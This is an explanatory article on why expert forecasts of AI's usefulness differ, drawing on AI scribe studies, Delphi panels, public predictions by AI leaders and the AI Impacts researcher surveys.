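# Expert forecasts of when AI will become useful, and why they differ

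## What it means to forecast when AI will be useful

A forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will be useful is an estimate of how long it will be before AI systems are worth using for some kind of real work. Two informed people asked on the same day can differ by more than a decade, with one answering "three to five years" and the other "about twenty years". They may hold opposed views of the technology, or they may agree on nearly everything and have answered different questions. This can happen because "useful" can refer to several events that happen years apart, and because a number of years alone leaves out most of what a forecast has to contain.

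The AI in question is mostly generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Developers train large language models, the systems that produce text, on very large collections of writing to predict what comes next. The models can then draft, summarise, translate and answer questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls their abilities "jagged", since a leading system may excel at a hard task and fail at an easier one. This unevenness alone makes it hard to give a single date for when AI will be useful.

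### Four events behind one word

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, separates three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and its effects on productivity, labour markets or security become measurable. Forecasting usefulness requires a fourth stage, because an AI system may be able to do a task long before its output is worth the effort of checking. The first of the four is feasibility, when a system could do a task, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The second is usefulness, when its output is worth using for real work despite the effort of checking and correcting it. The third is integration, when an organisation or profession uses it routinely in its normal workflow. The fourth is when the gain appears in productivity statistics, which measure output against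 the labour that went into it.

Clinical notes are a good case because the task is narrow and researchers have studied it closely. Doctors write a record of each visit, which takes up a good part of their day. An "ambient scribe" is software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then reviews and signs.

AI scribes were feasible early on. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes, each with one note by a clinician and one by the AI scribe. The AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The AI notes had their largest advantage in organisation and thoroughness, but they scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5 against 4.83), which a doctor has to check before signing the note.

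It is harder to judge whether the draft is useful enough to justify checking it. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, point out that a scribe can omit details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up. They want clinicians to verify medications, doses, allergies, negations, left and right, and the treatment plan before signing. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, and blinded raters scored the human notes higher in all five cases. One possible reason these results conflict with the outpatient trial is that the human note-takers wrote for a study, while the clinicians in the trial wrote during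 ordinary practice.

AI scribes save less time as the setting gets closer to ordinary work. In simulated primary care visits, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found 69.1% less time spent on documentation. At five US academic health systems, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (April 2026), found that scribes saved 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patient care, or about 10%, with no significant change in after-hours work. That average includes clinicians who had the tool but seldom used it. Those who used it in at least half their visits saved about 27 minutes, though clinicians at four of the five sites had chosen to adopt the scribe, and keen users may differ from other clinicians. In a randomised trial that Haimovich and Fazel review, one commercial scribe cut note-writing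 time by 9.5% and another produced no significant saving.

The most direct test of how much time goes into checking the AI's work comes from Singapore. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) had observers in the consulting room time nine experienced users, including the minutes they spent reviewing, editing and transferring the AI's draft. Documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, so the scribe was useful to these users by the strict definition, saving them about 48 seconds. Total time per patient did not change significantly, and the scribe did not free up appointments.

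Integration has its own timetable, which depends on what one counts. A forecaster who dates it from when hospitals buy AI will name an earlier year than one who dates it from when people use it regularly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals had a language model built into their electronic health record in 2024. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that by June 2025, 62.6% of the hospitals that use Epic, the largest US vendor of such records, had adopted an ambient scribe. That count includes every hospital whose parent system had installed a scribe or had begun to, so it reveals little about how much a given doctor uses one. Of the 1,357 adopters whose usage Rotenstein and colleagues could measure, 577 used the scribe for at least half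 of their notes.

AI tools can also become more useful as people get used to them. Clinicians at the US health system Providence at first spent more time after hours reviewing the AI's notes, but less as the tool became part of their routine, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*.

Productivity statistics come last and are the hardest to interpret. Physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who adopted scribes billed 5.8% more "relative value units", the measure US insurers use to price medical services, and saw 2.8% more patients. At Providence, billed units rose but appointments per day did not. The extra units may reflect more care or fuller billing for the same care, and the UCSF researchers leave that open. McDill (2026) describes the first nationwide study of the question, which uses claims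 from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and is due to finish in December 2026. Productivity gains can take far longer to appear across a whole economy. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains in American factories trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They doubt that AI must repeat this delay, since software spreads through existing networks almost at once.

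Someone who accepts all of these measurements could therefore say that AI is already useful for clinical notes, or that it won't be until well into the 2030s.

### What a complete forecast contains

"AI will be useful to doctors in about five years" is a vague forecast. A more precise one, invented here as an example, is "There is a 50% chance that by 31 December 2031 at least half of US physicians who see outpatients will sign AI-drafted notes for most of their visits, as measured by a named annual survey, provided that no new law forbids recording consultations." The second forecast specifies an event, a rule for deciding whether the event happened, a date, a probability and a condition.

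Forecasters call the rules that decide a question's answer its resolution criteria. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast the same questions, calls them "the backbone of any forecasting question" in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. *‘Operationalizable’ questions* quotes a test proposed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as decline. "When will AI be useful?" fails for the same reason. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, adds that the way a question is asked strongly affects how much the answers teach us. Among AI researchers, a change of wording can also move the forecast date by many years.

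Forecasters often don't state the conditions their forecasts depend on. Sarma and colleagues do say that their analysis largely assumes that investment and technical improvement continue, at whatever pace. They note that a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could cause another "AI winter", a period in which research slows down. A forecaster who allows for such setbacks will give a later date than one who excludes them, even if both expect the same progress in a normal year.

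The probability matters as much as the year. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster thinks about the invented event and arrives at these figures:

| Chance that it has happened | Lead time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | end of 2029 |
| 50% | 5 years | end of 2031 |
| 75% | 11 years | end of 2037 |
| 90% | 20 years | end of 2046 |

Lead time is the number of years between the day of the forecast and the event. Each row gives a percentile. The 25th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 25% chance that the event has happened. The 50th percentile, or median, is the date that the event is as likely to come before as after, in the forecaster's view, and here it is the end of 2031. The 50% range runs from the 25th percentile to the 75th, here from 2029 to 2037. A good forecaster's 50% ranges should contain the true date half of the time. This range extends two years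 before the median and six years after it. Such lopsided ranges are common for new technology, because a project can run decades late but cannot finish before the day of the forecast.

Some forecasters think an event may never happen. If this person gave "never" a 60% chance, there would be no median year at all.

A group also has a median, which is the middle one of its members' medians. If five people's medians are 2028, 2029, 2031, 2038 and 2050, the group's median is 2031. Their average is 2035 because the one late answer pulls it later, which is a reason to prefer medians. Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. The spread of those five dates measures how much people disagree, which is separate from how unsure each of them is, and a published "range" may refer to either.

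### When the two answers conflict

The two answers that seemed opposed can both come from the one set of beliefs in the table. If asked when a hospital should start to prepare, the forecaster might well say "three to five years", which covers the 25th percentile and the median. If asked when a hospital could count on AI-drafted notes, the same forecaster might say "about twenty years", when the forecast probability reaches 90%.

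Forecasts can also differ because they are about different events. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, since AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists forecast when the economy will change.

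Experts' forecasts may also differ because they have different work in mind. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, primary care clinicians saved about 27 minutes of documentation per eight patient hours, compared with 16 for clinicians as a whole, even with the same kind of tool in the same hospitals. *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), an interview study with experts who build data displays, warns that an expectation about a specialised analytical task may not hold for everyday use.

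Forecasts can also have different starting points, even when people are interviewed on the same day. One person may count from that day, and another from the day a regulator approves the product. One may have used a model released that month, while another gave up on a model from two years ago. The difference is clearer between interviews from different years. "Three to five years" meant 2026 to 2028 when someone said it in 2023, and means 2029 to 2031 at the end of 2026.

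When two forecasts use the same event, criteria, field, conditions and starting day, they conflict only if they give different probabilities that the event will have happened by the same date. Suppose one forecaster gives the clinical-notes event a 50% chance by the end of 2031 and another gives it 10%. Clearer definitions won't resolve this disagreement, and the outcome will only partly resolve it. If the event happens in time, an observer who had trusted both equally should now consider the first forecaster five times as credible as the second (50 divided by 10). If it doesn't, the observer should consider the second only 1.8 times as credible as the first (90 divided by 50). Sarma and colleagues hold that much of the dispute over AI is of this kind. They say that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

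### Who makes the forecasts

AI researchers know which technical problems have been solved recently and which have not, so they are best placed to estimate when a task will become technically feasible. They have no special knowledge of hospital budgets or billing rules, and they may lean optimistic, because people who expect little of a field are less likely to make a career in it. Leaders of AI companies see systems before release and decide how much to spend on the next ones. They also raise money based on their predictions, which is a reason to scrutinize their dates but not to dismiss them.

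Economists study how earlier technologies spread and how long their gains took to appear in economic statistics. This evidence helps forecast AI's integration and its effect on productivity only to the extent that AI resembles those technologies.

Practitioners, such as doctors who sign AI-drafted notes, know how serious an error is and how much of a draft they have to rewrite. Their estimates of how much time they save are less reliable. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, software logs showed that clinicians spent an average of 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, while most clinicians reported saving hours each week outside clinic time. The two measures cover somewhat different activities and groups of users, but the gap is a reason not to treat clinicians' own estimates as measurements.

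Executives of organisations that buy AI can report their own plans. Their answers are good evidence about next year's budget but rather poor evidence about the 2040s. In the survey by Everson and colleagues, 24.7% of hospitals planned to have generative AI in the health record within a year, and only 6.7% gave a five-year plan. Most of the other hospitals without a system had no plan.

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. They are skilled at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, though it takes around 100 questions to distinguish that skill from luck, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*. Tournament questions mostly resolve within months or a few years, so the record is weaker evidence of how well superforecasters can predict a date twenty years away. Members of the public have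 no such record and seldom have technical knowledge, but they decide what they will accept as patients and customers. None of the 39 patients whom Tan and colleagues surveyed expressed discomfort with the AI scribe. If many had refused to let it listen, integration would have come later, however good its notes were.

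## Interviews, Delphi panels and public statements

Many of the best-known estimates of when AI will be useful are stated as a number of years, such as "five to ten years", with no probability and no rule for deciding whether the estimate was right. They come from interviews, structured panels of experts, and essays and podcasts by individuals. These estimates are hard to score, but experts usually explain their reasons, which are often more useful than the number.

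Sometimes the interviewer chooses the timeframe of a prediction. For Quanta Magazine's *Where Do Scientists Think This Is All Going?*, writers interviewed close to 100 experts about AI in science and mathematics, and ended each interview by asking where they saw it going in the next five to ten years. If a biologist answered by describing a laboratory run by AI, they would not have estimated that such laboratories are five to ten years away, but a reader who sees only the answer can easily mistake it for that forecast.

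### How a Delphi panel works

The Delphi method collects expert judgement over several rounds without bringing the experts together. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, traces it to RAND in the late 1940s. An early and ambitious use was that of Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, who set up six panels to look up to fifty years ahead, one of them on automation. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The procedure ran as follows:

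1. The organisers ask an open question. Gordon and Helmer asked their science panel which major inventions were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and boiled the replies down to 49 items.
2. Each member answers alone, and nobody learns who gave which answer. For each item, members of the science panel divided their probability among a series of periods, from which Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person saw a 50% chance.
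3. The organisers send back the group's result, usually the median and the quartiles (the dates that cut off the earliest quarter and the latest quarter of the answers). They ask anyone who differs strongly from the majority to explain why, and pass the reasons on.
4. The members reconsider and answer again.
5. The organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds, or once the answers have converged or no longer change. Gordon and Helmer planned four rounds, about two months apart, and dropped items along the way when the answers were close enough.

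A date from this study is therefore the group's median forecast and has a probability attached, though people who quote it later tend to mention only the year.

Gordon and Helmer kept their experts anonymous so that a persuasive speaker, a famous name or a visible majority could not sway them, as can happen in a meeting. Exchanging reasons also brought out considerations that dates alone would have hidden. When the science panel estimated when hereditary defects would be corrected by altering genes, a minority held out for a much later date or for "never". They argued that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which would be out of reach until someone learned to grow it outside the womb. Over three rounds of estimates, the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1990–2010.

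Such narrowing was typical. When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the distance between the quartiles usually shrank to about five eighths of its original size, and in the automation panel to about three quarters. It is not clear that the members had learned anything, because people who find out that their answer is unusual may move towards the middle simply because it is the middle. Sackman, who examined about 150 Delphi studies for RAND a decade later, called the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also found considerable evidence that experts' results were often indistinguishable from those of laymen, and recommended that institutions drop the method until someone had validated it. His verdict was harsh given the limited evidence, and he conceded that he had suggested, but not proven, that most Delphi results were unreliable. Gordon and Helmer had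 already admitted that feedback exerts a mild social pressure, and that changes in wording and panel membership made the rounds harder to compare.

### What the 1964 panel expected of automation

The dates of 1964 have mostly come due, so there is a better test than arguing about the procedure. These are some of the automation panel's final answers:

| Development | Median date | Middle half of the answers |
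|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft and predicts its path | 1974 | 1970–1977 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making at management level | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| International agreements that guarantee everyone an economic minimum out of the gains from automation | 2024 | 2018–2100 |

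The answers to the IQ item changed as Gordon and Helmer revised the question. They first asked when machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". They then asked when a machine would comprehend IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2025. Finally, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to between 1984 and 2000.

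The panel agreed much more closely once the question was better worded, but the date it agreed on was wrong. Models that can answer general printed questions with accompanying diagrams arrived in the 2020s, about two decades after even the latest date in the final range. The wider range from the previous round had at least extended to 2025. A panel's agreement is therefore poor evidence that its date is right, although failure to agree on a clearly worded question is reasonable evidence that nobody knows the date.

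Gordon and Helmer listed the items in order of their median dates, so some of the other dates can be roughly inferred from the order. The panel expected office automation to displace a quarter of the work force, and translation programs to produce correct grammar, between 1974 and 1979. It expected automated interpretation of medical symptoms between 1979 and 1990. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a retrospective for RAND, Bauman (2020) counts automated translators among the predictions that came true. But machine translation that ordinary people would rely on came decades after the 1970s, and a forecast that is right about an event can still mislead people who plan around its date. Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction. According to Bauman, the population panel expected 8 billion people by 2100, and the world had 7.8 billion in 2020.

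The item on management decisions is impossible to score because it is unclear whether, for example, an airline program that sets fares would count. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that was bound to happen gradually. The integration of AI into a profession is also gradual.

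Panel members also disagreed more about developments they expected further in the future. Across the panels, the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the median lead time. If the median was x years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran from about ⅔x to 1⅔x. For a development twelve years away, that means from 8 to 20 years. So even after several rounds of feedback, and with everyone reading the same wording, one well-informed member could easily give a number two and a half times as large as another's. The gap between "three to five years" and "about twenty" is larger, but not so much larger that it needs a special explanation, especially when the two people have never discussed their forecasts.

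Several of the panels also gave a date by which they were 90% confident that each item would have happened. This was typically 1.8 times as far off as the 50% date, so a panel with a median of eleven years would have been 90% confident at about twenty. In hindsight this factor looks too small. The 50% date for the IQ machine was 26 years away in 1964. Multiplying that by 1.8 gives a 90% date of about 2011, which was still too early.

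Specialists can be too optimistic even when they forecast their own trade over a fairly short period. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (2020) describes a Delphi exercise on the future of manufacturing that the International Institution for Production Engineering Research ran in the 1970s. The participants reached good consensus on 94 events, 24 of which pointed to a fully automatic, computer-run factory well before the end of the century. Their median forecast was that software to automate and optimise every step in making a part would be "in wide use" by 1980, and that complete plants would be automated by 1985. The software forecast therefore covered adoption as well as feasibility. Computer-controlled machine tools did spread in those years, but half a century later people still work in most factories.

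### Agreement without a date

Researchers have since asked Delphi panels about large language models, but not always for dates. For *Potential of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Denecke, May and Rivera Romero (2024) ran three rounds between April and June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Twenty-eight researchers, most of them in health informatics or computer science, answered the first round, 23 the second and 21 the third. The organisers drew 65 new statements from the replies to open questions, and the panel then rated these on five-point scales. After each round, members received their own answers and charts of how the group had voted. Denecke and colleagues had planned to stop if the panel agreed on everything and had nothing new to add, if disagreements held steady over two rounds, or if more than 30% of the panel dropped out.

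In the last round, all 21 participants agreed that health care professionals will use applications based on language models, though only two agreed strongly. None of the published items covered when this would happen. Six of the 21 agreed that other technologies would replace language models within five years, which was the only statement with a time limit.

The panel agreed unanimously, but the question gave no date, so its members may have had very different forecasts in mind. One may have pictured a few enthusiasts using language models in 2024, and another routine use on every ward in 2045. The spread of AI scribes shows that the first forecast came true almost at once. The second is unsettled, since many clinicians who have a scribe still write most of their notes without it. The members also differed on how much would change, and only 12 of the 21 thought that future health care would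 rely on language models to a high extent.

In their tables, Denecke and colleagues used "agreement" for any statement on which the middle half of the answers lay within one point of each other. The term therefore means that the answers were similar, not that the panel accepted the statement. The members "agreed" about whether language models would reduce health care costs, for example, although only eight of them expected a reduction.

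The study lists obstacles to adoption. All 21 members held that successful adoption would require training for health professionals and standards for assessing quality. Eighteen expected unresolved responsibility for errors to hold adoption back, and 17 thought that any decision-support system would have to work with the existing electronic health record. A forecaster can estimate how long each obstacle will last, which is a better way to arrive at a date than asking experts for one directly. Some of the obstacles turned out to be smaller than they seemed. Fourteen of the 21 expected language models to lack integration into clinical systems, yet by the next year nearly a third of US hospitals had one built into the health record.

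In *Friend or foe?*, Fecher, Hebing and colleagues (2023) put 12 open questions to 72 researchers who work on technology and society, 52 of whom answered a second questionnaire. One question was how language models would affect scientific practice within the next five to ten years. They sorted the replies into a hopeful scenario, in which AI takes over repetitive work and leaves scientists free to think, and a bleak one, in which journals fill with plausible nonsense. They did not report how many people expected each change or by what year, and they remarked that concrete predictions were difficult so soon after ChatGPT appeared.

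Their results are more informative about how researchers saw language models in 2023 than about the future. Nearly 60% of the panel already used the models in their own work or intended to, and 86.5% considered them valuable for administrative tasks. The panel listed invented references and knowledge that ended in 2021 among the models' limitations, though some members noted that newer models might overcome such faults. This is a reason to ask what any long estimate is based on. If someone predicts twenty years because of a particular fault, that estimate is no longer justified once developers fix it.

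### Predictions by prominent individuals

People have made public, dated predictions about AI since the field's early years. In October 1964 the journalist Gilbert Burck wrote that "in twenty years or so" computers would mass-produce popular tunes more cheaply than professional songwriters (Fortune, *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, 2024). Software that produces passable songs on request took about sixty years to arrive. In the 1970s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky reportedly expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years", which was also too early.

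The heads of the leading AI companies now make the most quoted predictions. In April 2024 Elon Musk of xAI said in an interview that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in the essay *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was possible in "a few thousand days". In October Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence was five to ten years away, and later that year gave it about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

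Only the last of these includes a probability. A few thousand days could mean 2,000, which would end in early 2030, or 4,000, which would end in 2035. "As early as 2026" gives only the early end of a range. In November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, used the same form to report experts' view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Someone could say that whether they gave 2027 a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Musk's two years ran out in April 2026, and whether his prediction came true depends on which abilities count as being smart.

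All four men were also predicting the arrival of AI far more capable than a useful tool has to be. A tool can save an accountant an hour a day without outthinking a Nobel laureate, so anyone who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 presumably expects useful AI sooner. But a person can use a language model every morning and still doubt that human-level AI will come in this generation.

Statements by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, show how much a forecast depends on the threshold for usefulness. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, would need about a decade before they really worked, meaning that one could employ them like a colleague or an intern. His reasons were that agents could not keep learning from experience or operate a computer reliably. In February 2026, Karpathy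 wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December 2025 and basically worked since. The two statements are compatible because an agent can write good software and still make a poor colleague. But a software company that had put off its plans because of the ten-year forecast would have been wrong within months.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer security researcher Carlini (2025) argues for very wide error bars and does not name a year. Carlini would not be surprised if within three to five years language models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts. Carlini would also not be surprised if after five years they had only become cheaper and somewhat better, as ordinary products do, but expects something in between.

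The case against a confident late date is that nobody has found a law that limits language models. Physics explains why a hot air balloon will never reach the moon, but the supposed limits of language models have been ones that critics proposed and models then exceeded. Carlini was one of those critics. From about 2018 to 2021, Carlini regarded the models as toys without practical use and believed that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. By 2025, they had become extremely useful in Carlini's own work. Carlini suggests that sceptics write down now which achievement would change their minds, so that they cannot change the standard afterwards.

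Carlini uses the American space programme to argue against confidence in an early date. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and then fourfold in another four, so a sensible observer in the 1960s could have expected a base on the moon, but the funding then fell. Language models had also advanced largely through increased spending. Carlini estimates that the most expensive training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later. If data, computing power or investors' patience ran out, progress could slow even without reaching a physical limit.

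Carlini also wrote that developers using the output of one generation of models to train the next would be evidence for the fast future, and that a string of expensive models that barely improved on their predecessors would be evidence for the plateau. Readers can use these signs to revise their views before the five years are over, which makes the essay more useful than most predictions with a date attached. But it can't be scored as a forecast, because "I wouldn't be surprised" could mean a 10% chance or a 40% one, and nearly any outcome fits two extremes with most of the probability somewhere between them.

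### Why so many answers are about twenty years

Forecasters have a reputation for always predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions from a collection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had gathered. The predictions did cluster around that figure, with more than a third giving a date 15 to 25 years ahead, but most fell outside that range. One plausible reason for the cluster is that twenty years is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will check the prediction.

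Armstrong and Sotala's data did not support their other finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that the experts had no special knowledge. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts pointed out that the data contained no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and they acknowledged the error. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column.

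AI Impacts later corrected and re-analysed the data, and found that people who predict AI in public give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Among the public predictors, researchers working on general intelligence were more optimistic than other AI researchers. One would expect both patterns if people who think something big is coming soon are the most likely to write about it. A collection of public statements can therefore show which positions informed people hold, but not how many hold each one.

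Delphi panels and interviews can also be unrepresentative, because the organisers choose whom to ask. Half of the respondents in 1964 worked for RAND in some capacity. Twenty of the 21 people in Denecke and colleagues' last round worked in academia, and seven had only tried ChatGPT and knew little about the technology behind it. Fecher and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and acknowledged that this may have brought in people at ease with technology. None of these groups represents doctors, scientists or AI experts in general.

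Estimates without probabilities, such as "three to five years", cannot show calibration either, which is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Carlini did give one probability, in a challenge to anyone who could name a set of simple tasks that near-future models would fail. Carlini proposed publishing the set and waiting a year or two, and gave the models a 70% chance of winning. A few dozen such bets would give some evidence of how good Carlini's judgement is.

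### Who gains from an early or a late date

Company leaders can raise money by forecasting early dates, which may tempt them to exaggerate but may also help the forecasts come true. Gordon and Helmer worried that publishing a forecast could help cause or prevent the event, and worked out what an honest forecaster should do. Let f(x) be the chance that the event happens if the published forecast is x. The honest forecast is the one for which f(x) = x, because it remains accurate after publication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has a 20% chance of success if a famous expert forecasts 0%, and that every 10 points the expert adds attract enough investment to raise the real chance by 5 points. Then f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x, and the honest forecast is 40%. An expert who announces 90% will raise the real chance to 65%, but the forecast will still be 25 points too high.

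Carlini thought publicity could also delay the progress that AI companies had promised, because constant hype without visible benefits could turn the public against AI and cut off its funding.

Sceptics have interests too, though people discuss them less. In Fecher and colleagues' survey, 82.7% of the researchers rejected the idea that language models could replace researchers. Only two of Denecke and colleagues' 21 panellists saw a reduced need for medical professionals as a likely risk. Both groups may well be right, and they know their work better than most AI developers do, but few people are quick to conclude that their own profession is replaceable. Reputation matters as well. Someone who has called the technology a toy for years has to admit a mistake to call it useful, and Carlini describes changing one's mind about a strong belief as uncomfortable. An expert who says "twenty years"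 also takes little risk, because they will seldom have to answer for the forecast while still in the same job.

A speaker's motives affect how much weight a statement deserves, though they do not determine whether it is right. A statement deserves more weight than usual when it goes against the speaker's own interest, as when an AI company's chief executive names a distant date or a radiologist expects hospitals to need fewer radiologists. Carlini wrote about a possible plateau a week before starting work at Anthropic, and disclosed the new job in the essay.

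## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

Surveys can avoid two weaknesses of interviews and public statements by inviting everyone in a defined group, instead of hand-picked individuals, and by asking for a probability with every date. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asking when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

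The research group AI Impacts has run four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Journalists mostly quote its date for machines that outperform people at everything, but the organisers also ask about ordinary tasks, such as building a website or wiring a house. They randomly assign respondents different versions of the same question, and the results show that for some questions wording alone moves the forecast date by decades.

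### How the answers become a date

In October 2023 the organisers wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 15% replied, or 2,778 people. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and drew 738 replies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI's dangers. The organisers paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders. Before the survey, they tested the questions by having people explain their reasoning as they answered.

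Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They gave each respondent four of 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would want to.

For each task, a respondent gives three estimates, each pairing a number of years with a probability. Half of the respondents say how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI can do the task, which Grace and colleagues call the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half say how likely it is that AI will be able to do the task within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, which is the fixed-years framing. Each respondent gets the same framing throughout.

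Three points are not a complete forecast, so the analysts fit a curve to them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and trail off into the distant future. Two numbers determine the curve: its shape k, and its scale θ in years. The chance that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ sᵏ⁻¹ e^(−s/θ) ds

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. The analysts choose the k and θ that minimise the squared differences between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities. Take someone who sees a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates, which is a good fit.

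The analysts then average everybody's curves, year by year:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The result is a pooled distribution, and the headline date is the year in which it reaches 50%. If one of two respondents gives an event a 95% chance by 2030 and the other gives it 5%, their pooled chance is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even. A pooled distribution therefore combines each forecaster's uncertainty with the disagreement between forecasters, and nobody can separate the two from the final curve alone.

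### What researchers expected of practical tasks

The pooled forecasts from 2023 gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do several tasks with obvious commercial value by 2028. These included coding an entire payment-processing website from scratch, downloading an open-source language model and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose) without help, and producing a new song that listeners could not tell from a real one by a hit artist such as Taylor Swift. The respondents expected 33 of the 39 tasks, including folding laundry, to be feasible within ten years.

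Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, list the six tasks that respondents expected to take longer:

| Task | Lead time to a 50% chance | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 years | 2035 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 years | 2035 |
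| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 years | 2042 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 years | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years | 2050 |

The survey gives several dates for when AI will be useful in AI research. Respondents expected AI to be able to fine-tune a model by 2028, replicate a paper by about 2035 and write one by about 2042. The organisers also asked when machines could do the whole job of an AI researcher, and the forecast date was later than for any of the 39 tasks. A single population of experts, surveyed in a single month, thus gave dates more than twenty years apart for one line of work. These dates are consistent because the questions asked about different abilities.

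These forecasts are for when AI could feasibly do a task, and it may become useful well after that. It may also become useful before the ESPAI date, because most of the milestones require AI to do the whole task alone. A programmer who lets a model draft half of a payment site may save a lot of time years before any model can build the site unaided.

The pooled dates also hide how much the respondents disagreed. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw answers, using the job of retail salesperson as an example. Some respondents, who all work in the same field and had read the same definition, were asked for the chance that machines could do that job better and more cheaply than people by 2043. The middle half of their answers ran from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% from 10% to 98%.

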